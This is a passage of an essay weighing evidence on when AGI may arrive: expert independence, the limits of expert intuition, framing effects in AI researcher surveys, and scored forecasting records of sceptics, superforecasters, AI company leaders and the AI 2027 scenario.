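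Experts can fail this test even if they have never met. If ten professors doubt near-term AGI because they disliked the same boastful keynote, their doubts share a cause that has little to do with when AGI will arrive. Kahane quotes a similar argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit about attitudes that evolution has given everyone. Parfit argues that if we would all have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it is justified.

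Some philosophers would treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field very often share influences. He says an expert can still add evidence by reaching the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or by examining a colleague's reasons critically enough to have caught a mistake.

The technical sceptics do fairly well on this test. Gary Marcus's doubts about generalisation, Richard Sutton's about learning from experience and Yann LeCun's about the limits of text are different arguments, and any one could be wrong even if the others were right. This variety is a good sign but not proof, because people who share a dislike can also find different arguments to justify it afterwards. If ten experts of the second kind had three independent lines of evidence between them, the estimate would fall to about 14%.

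Believers in near-term AGI have the same problem. If ten people now expect AGI sooner because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, their views add little evidence beyond the assessment itself, except where they checked it or had data of their own.

### Whether anyone can have a feel for the date

Experts sometimes know things they can't put into an argument. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Perhaps Clara's feeling that AGI is far away is of this kind.

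The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expert intuition but came to largely agree about when to trust it. According to their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with rapid and clear feedback. Chess players, firefighters and some nurses meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters don't, and the paper cites research in which experts' forecasts of this kind were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

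Forecasts of AGI meet neither condition. AGI hasn't been invented, so nobody knows which cues precede it, and nobody has been able to practise forecasting it and learn from the results. The feedback that does exist is one-sided. Someone who had said every year since 1956 that AGI would not arrive within ten years would now have made about sixty correct forecasts in a row without knowing anything about computers. Until AGI arrives, every year makes sceptics look right, whether their reasons are good or bad. Believers also get misleading encouragement whenever a model beats a benchmark, because the result doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

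AI researchers do have intuitive skill at other things. They often learn within days whether a change to a model's training has helped, so they can develop a feel for what will work. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated" expertise, and think it is the rule among professionals. A financial analyst may be good at judging a firm's commercial prospects but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Both experts and their audience find it hard to see where the skill ends. The experience of Andrew Ng and Demis Hassabis should count for a lot on how to train a network, but for much less on when AGI will arrive.

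Confidence doesn't help identify the experts who know, either. Kahneman and Klein report that it often depends on how consistent a person's information is rather than how good it is, so people can be very sure of something based on weak, repetitive evidence. This is a reason to be equally wary of Ng's confidence that AGI is far off and Dario Amodei's confidence that it is near.

A formal model can do better than intuition when cues are weak, because it applies them consistently. But Kahneman and Klein say a good model needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and AGI offers none of these. The advantage of models like the AI Futures Project's is that anyone can inspect their assumptions. A critic can replace a doubling time of four months with one of six and see how the date changes, but can't test Clara's thirty years of experience in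 the same way.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

Goldman's paper is about people who have to choose between two experts and can't become experts themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

An outsider often can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but may be able to see who answers objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, that is some evidence that the first knows more. In the dispute over Apple's puzzle study, for example, an outsider who couldn't test the models could still see that Apple's team accepted one of Lawsen's criticisms and had a specific answer to another. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies may show only that someone is a practised debater. This is a serious problem when so much of the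 argument takes place on podcasts.

Agreement among experts counts as evidence only to the extent that their judgments are independent. Credentials show that other experts approve of someone's methods and knowledge. They help an outsider decide to trust Clara over a stranger on social media, but not whether to trust Ng or Hassabis. They also certify skill at building or studying AI, which Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest is different from skill at predicting when AGI will arrive.

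Signs of bias are easier for an outsider to find. Goldman thinks it reasonable to favour an expert with no apparent bias over one with a strong financial interest. But he notes that both experts often have interests, and that a whole field can share a bias, for example by exaggerating the strength of its evidence to attract funding. AI companies have by far the most money at stake, but some sceptics have a rival method to promote or an audience that expects doubt. An outsider who discounts only one side for its motives will end up with an estimate that reflects the other side's motives.

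Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can say today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. People who can't follow an astronomer's calculations still have reason to trust the prediction if the astronomer has been right about many earlier eclipses. There have been no earlier arrivals of AGI to predict, so an outsider can check only nearer and smaller predictions, such as what the next models will be able to do, and then has to judge how much skill at those carries over to predicting the date of AGI.

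## What surveys of AI researchers do and do not show

Sceptics often cite surveys of AI researchers, and the median dates for human-level AI in the best-known surveys are late. But the typical respondent also gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and changes in the wording of the question moved the answers by decades.

### How AI Impacts collects forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, 738 researchers from two conferences took part. The October 2023 survey covered three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 researchers took part.

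AI Impacts asks about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the mean probability for each year. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 60%, the combined forecast is 22%, although two of the three think it very unlikely.

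In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts the 20% point at 2031. AGI is a lower bar than HLMI, so these researchers should have given it at least as high a chance by each date. The forecast therefore doesn't support a 1% chance of AGI within ten years, though it could seem to if one looked only at the median.

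The 50% date had been 2060 just a year earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. The larger sample doesn't explain the later change, because researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. The researchers were probably reacting to the launch of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and got a median of 2040 to 2050, close to the dates from the 2023 survey, though their definition of HLMI was easier to meet. Armstrong and colleagues found that published predictions of human-level AI tended to fall 15 to 25 years ahead. The 50% dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys were further away, at 45 and 38 years, but the 2023 survey's was 24 years away.

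### The 69-year gap

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about the automation of all occupations. The two events should nearly coincide, yet in all three surveys the forecast date for automating all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all occupations | Gap |
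|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this can't explain much of the gap. By Adamczewski's figures, the chance of automating all occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. The assumption could account for that difference only if respondents expected at least a 60% chance of a disruption that prevents automation before 2051 (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

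The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. If so, either the HLMI respondents overlooked hard cases or the others dwelt on them too much, and we can't tell which from the survey.

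People who had already worked out when human-level AI would arrive should have given similar dates to both questions. The large gap suggests that many respondents came up with an answer on the spot. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it. They then extended that rate of progress and got a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for all occupations.

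A sceptic who quotes 2116 and a believer who quotes 2047 are therefore both relying on how the question was worded. Adamczewski found that others had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the occupations date, so readers have mostly seen the earlier date.

### Asking for dates or for probabilities

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that respondents asked how likely HLMI was within fixed periods forecast a 50% chance within 34 years, while those asked when it would reach fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 17 years. They found the same tendency in 2016 and 2022.

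They don't explain it, but one possible reason is that the second format requires a date by which HLMI is 90% likely, which is awkward for someone who thinks it may never arrive. In the first format, that person can enter a low number each time.

The two effects together are very large. Adamczewski published the raw answers, which show what the median respondent in each group expected over the next twenty years.

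| Event within 20 years | Respondents who gave dates | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| Automation of all occupations | Under 10% | 2% |

The typical researcher put the chance of machines outperforming people at everything within twenty years at either 50% or 2%, depending on how the question was worded.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it keeps every version of the questions because the answers are sensitive to framing, and that it highlights this sensitivity when it reports results. Using the same questions each time also makes the trend more trustworthy than any single date. The question format can't explain why the 2023 dates were earlier than the 2022 dates, since both surveys used both formats.

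### What an average hides

The method of combining answers matters too. Averaging the dates would not give a useful estimate, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, but the median was 20.

Averaging probabilities avoids this, but the result is barely affected by how confident the strongest sceptics are. If one researcher says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Adamczewski estimates that the published method is roughly equivalent to treating every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%.

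He prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Using the median and merging the questions about tasks and occupations, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends always showing the spread of opinion as well. For 2048, a quarter of the researchers gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. So some researchers were confidently sceptical in 2023, but they were a minority. On the occupations question, many thought full automation by 2100 was almost certain and many others thought it was almost impossible, so an average in the middle matches few researchers' views.

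A larger sample doesn't fix this. The 2023 forecast has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues point out that this only means they know the average opinion more precisely, not that the researchers agree more.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The more than 1,000 researchers surveyed gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Even these answers are now two years old, and METR's 50% time horizons have grown more than tenfold since the survey was conducted.

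In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 for AGI, although researchers may now give much earlier dates, as they did after ChatGPT. Other recent surveys don't include a question about dates. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. People can want that because they think AGI is close, or because they dislike what AI is already doing.

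### The 76% who doubted scaling

The other survey that sceptics often cite comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025 it published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 senior researchers, together with a survey of the society's members and wider community. The survey had 475 respondents; 67% worked mainly in academia and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025).

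In the survey's famous result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune used this as evidence that most academics in the field agreed with Yann LeCun. That is reasonable because LeCun's claim was also about scaling, although 475 volunteers are not the whole field. The headline of Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* went further and called the investment a "dead end". The respondents hadn't said that. A data centre can earn back its cost, or run experiments that lead to a better method, even if scaling never produces AGI.

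The result isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive either, because the question didn't mention a date. François Chollet doubted that scaling language models would be enough, yet in August 2025 he expected AGI in about five years. Someone else might think that scaling will work but that the necessary chips and power plants will take until 2050. Chollet would count among the 76% and the other person would not, although Chollet expects AGI much sooner.

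"Scaling up current AI approaches" is also vague, because it may or may not include the reinforcement learning and software tools that developers were already adding. About 62% of those who answered a separate question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit symbols and rules. A language model that writes and runs its own search program might meet that condition. The doubters could therefore be right about scaling even if one of today's AI companies builds AGI in a few years.

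AAAI also let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered questions on reasoning, and 31% answered questions on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% figure may therefore be based on far fewer than 475 people.

### What researchers think about hype

AAAI asked about hype directly. In the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, from a panel chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. When asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% said hype was driving its direction, 12% said theoretical work was suffering, and 4% said fewer students were interested in academic research.

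Only 36% of the 475 respondents, or about 171 people, answered this part, so the 79% is about 135 people, or 28% of everyone who took the survey. The theme's guiding question was how to challenge exaggerated claims about AI, which would tend to attract people annoyed by such claims, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected. Two of the questions were also poorly worded. "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" assumes that a mismatch exists and does harm. Someone who thought the public *under*estimated AI should also have said that perception didn't match reality, but the panel took the answers to mean that the public overestimated it.

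Still, many researchers probably thought in early 2025 that AI was overhyped. Their main complaint was that hype affects which projects researchers pursue, and that would be a problem whether AGI was five years away or fifty. The complaint doesn't show that annoyance at the hype had changed anyone's timeline.

A larger survey from University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing that. In June and July 2024, researchers answered one question about whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable, and another about what one thing about AI most worried them. Of the 4,260 in the final sample, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who disagreed, but of only 2% of those who agreed.

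Both a reaction against hype and sound reasoning would produce this pattern. People who have concluded on technical grounds that AGI may never arrive will see confident promises of it as exaggerated, and worry about them more. The survey can't show which came first, and O'Donovan and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't establish a cause. About nine in ten of the doubters named something other than hype as their main worry. If irritation with hype were the usual reason for doubting AGI, we might expect more of them to mention it.

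Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry, by 7% to 4%, so complaints about hype can't come only from outsiders' distrust of the industry. But the survey doesn't show when respondents expect AGI, because "inevitable" could mean in 2030 or in 2300, and the survey left AGI undefined.

### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. University College London invited 99,516 researchers, and the final sample of 4,260 was 4.3% of those invited. The official response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it includes everyone who started the questionnaire.

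A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who answer think like the people who don't. To check, AI Impacts looked up demographic details of many non-respondents in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people of the same age and nationality can still disagree about AGI, and those with strong views may be keener to answer. If people who doubt scaling were three times as likely to respond as people who believe in it, a survey of an evenly split field would find 75% doubters. There is no evidence that this happened in AAAI's survey, but its figures don't rule it out.

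The bias could also run the other way. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Survey results also depend on who is invited. In all three of the AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. This suggests that a different mix of countries would give a different headline date. G. A. Cohen similarly found that philosophers' views depended on where they had studied. The gap between company insiders and the public is much larger. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff have seen more of the technology, but they also have more to gain from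 its success.

Even a perfectly representative survey would measure only what researchers believe. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that surveys of predictions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the London team says that the value of its own respondents' views did not lie in their "predictive power". The criticism applies more to how people quote the 2047 date than to the survey itself. Adamczewski relied on the probabilities that AI Impacts collected to show how deeply researchers disagreed. Grace and colleagues also accept that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and that the respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

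Researchers are still better placed than most people to know what current methods can do and which problems are hard. Their answers therefore have some value as a starting point, especially against the claim that experts have ruled out near-term AGI. But the respondents never had the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, and surveying 2,778 of them doesn't make up for that. Some researchers would like to create such feedback. In AAAI's questions on hype, 59% supported a public collection of predictions about AI that the community would regularly check for accuracy.

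## How sceptics and believers have scored as forecasters

Several groups collect predictions about AI and check them against what happened. Over the past few years, most forecasters expected AI to do worse on tests than it did, while the heads of AI companies expected it to change work sooner than it has. Almost all the forecasts anyone can score so far are about test results, revenue and similar measures, which are much narrower than AGI.

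### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Three years later, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI advances that later happened.

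| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
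| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly each result favours the experts, since forecasters score well when they give a high probability to what then happens. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI benchmarks would then favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results depended on improvements in the same few language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests. If we treat them as a single test with a typical ratio, the odds are only about 2.8 to 1 (the fourth root of 65).

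These four questions also favour anyone who expects rapid progress, because all four advances happened. A hypothetical enthusiast who gave each of them 95% would beat the experts by a factor of about 400. But suppose the enthusiast also gave 95% to two advances that did not happen, and the experts gave those 2%. Each miss cuts the lead by a factor of about 20 (0.98 ÷ 0.05), so the two together eliminate it.

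A fair score therefore has to include predictions of change that failed. In the tournament, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' tendency to expect slow change seems to have helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI.

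Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely disasters that didn't happen. Still, it is a reason to take a trend seriously over two or three years, even when experts feel sure that it will break.

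### What believers expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers for forecasts of 2025. The 421 respondents were a good sample of believers in near-term AGI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most were fairly new to the field. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

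| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
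| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, with one large underestimate and one modest overestimate. They did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, although they are often accused of believing the industry's hype. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which relied on an old number for OpenAI. But many of them expected revenue to grow threefold at most, which would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. They were also overconfident, since their 80% confidence intervals contained the true revenue only 58% of the time.

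They made the opposite mistake about public concern, expecting more than three times as much as the polls showed. Some thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a leading political issue within the year.

The survey also found no clear link between respondents' timelines and their forecasting skill. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the later dates were mostly in the 2030s. The survey included hardly any confident sceptics, so it can't show how they would have done.

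### The LEAP panel and Benjamin Todd's scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, LEAP, covers a wider range of opinion, with AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were predicting. Gizmodo presented this as a rebuke to Silicon Valley in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

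About a year later, many of the panel's forecasts look too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened.

- On FrontierMath, Todd expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average. AI reached 53% a year early.
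- Most of the panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

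Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. All these groups did worst at forecasting progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three are still within the ranges he gave and two were much too low. He says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because he did not know whether the faster progress would last.

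Todd has a stake in this conclusion, because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of falling for hype. But the panel's organisers had set the questions beforehand, which limited his ability to pick convenient ones. A better objection is that most of the large forecasting errors concern tests. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

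Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. In 2022 they expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but by spring 2026 their median date for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. They also expected faster progress on ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

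Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, warned that an early win for AI might mean little. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where machines have an advantage, and the human score comes from a single round in 2024. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found AI and superforecasters statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment's objections still apply to that result, but other evidence also suggests that AI has caught up. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in August. He works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

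Forecasters have overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that 352 researchers had predicted in 2016 for twelve AI milestones, and found six too early and six too late. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions from a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and showed no bias overall. They did only slightly better than someone who had spread their probability evenly over every possible answer. Most of those questions closed before or soon after the launch of ChatGPT, so the consistent underestimates mainly date from the past few years.

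### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month and gives figures for many of them. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, grade the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. If the scenario reaches some figure after two months and the world takes six, the world is moving at about a third of the scenario's pace on that measure. This is roughly what happened with OpenAI's valuation, which rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025 instead of June. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They raised that to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August Lifland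 and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Such a shortfall would delay the dates less than one might expect. The scenario's takeover of coding comes about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace it would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and at 75% it would take until around August 2027.

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine very different measures. In February they averaged by category and got 58% to 66%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and the median of the 15 was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the authors thought deserved less weight. They were also grading their own work, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. By their account, OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Todd adds that the scenario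 predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind the scenario, which has them rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best real score was 74.5%. The worst error was about public attention, as it was for the AI Digest's readers. AI has not become as prominent among voters' concerns as the authors expected, although they suspect that the poll they chose misses a real rise. Their account of China in mid-2026 also looks wrong, because the Chinese government doesn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority.

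The world had also lagged behind the scenario in how much AI contributed to AI research, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic reversed that finding. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is now speeding up research as much as the scenario projected for five months from now. Their calculation depends on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. 凤凰网 points out that METR called this guess very uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

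The scenario followed its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is still faster than at least one author expected.

### Company leaders' missed dates

The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that records prominent predictions about AI, had settled five of its eleven cases by September 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of the five as misses. Three came from company leaders:

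- Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), this had shrunk to a claim about code at Anthropic by the time the deadline passed.
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.
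- Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025.

The other wrong forecast is Geoffrey Hinton's. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The only correct one is Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

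Not all of these verdicts are fair. Altman's "may" means that his statement could hardly turn out false, so he deserves little credit if agents succeed. Hinton's forecast is marked as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 over about a decade. But he predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists do, which employment figures don't measure. Failed bullish forecasts also enter a ledger like this first, because a prediction that something will happen by 2025 fails in 2025, while a prediction that it won't happen before 2035 can't come true until 2035. Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is a decade away is therefore still pending.

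Still, the company leaders' dates were wrong, and everyone who relied on them would have planned for changes that didn't come. Todd judges the leaders less harshly, by a different measure. He says that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. He therefore treats a forecast that comes true a year late as a small error, whereas in the ledger it is a complete failure. Altman's forecast fits Todd's rule fairly well. By spring 2026, the software firm studied by He and colleagues was getting much more code from each engineer with AI, though the effect had been modest in 2025.

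However, Todd's rule allows a lot of extra time. Tripling Musk's one-year forecast moves the deadline to the end of 2027, so nobody can yet say that the rule fails, even for him. Nobody has tested it on forecasts of several years either. It would turn Demis Hassabis's expectation of AGI in two to three years into a range of two to nine years, which is wide but still entirely near-term.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, so a bigger test is due now. By "powerful AI" it meant AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* noted that no other AI company seemed to have an official forecast of this kind. Anthropic deserves credit for making a claim that others can check. By January 2026 Amodei was already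 saying it could take a few more years. The best models have produced mathematics of that standard, but METR found in November that they are still weak at research judgement, so success across most disciplines by early 2027 looks doubtful.

Believers outside the companies have a mixed record as well. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade away, as clearly wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts had no probabilities attached, so it is hard to say whether a 48% hit rate is good, which depends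 on how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

### Marcus's bet and Brooks's scorecards

Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks are among the few sceptics who have made forecasts precise enough to score. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks come from Marcus's earlier criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it doesn't.

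At these odds Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000), and Marcus needs only 9%. Brundage therefore had to be very confident to accept the bet, whereas even someone who thought AI had an 80% chance of managing all eight tasks should have taken Marcus's side. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, so their doubts were much more about how many tasks AI would manage by the bet's deadline than about whether it would progress. The bet has a year left to run.

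Brooks has a longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, human space travel, and robotics and AI, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh review. The next, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, described what he had nearly got wrong and what he had failed to foresee in 2018. Hardly anyone else in this debate has checked their own forecasts in public for so long.

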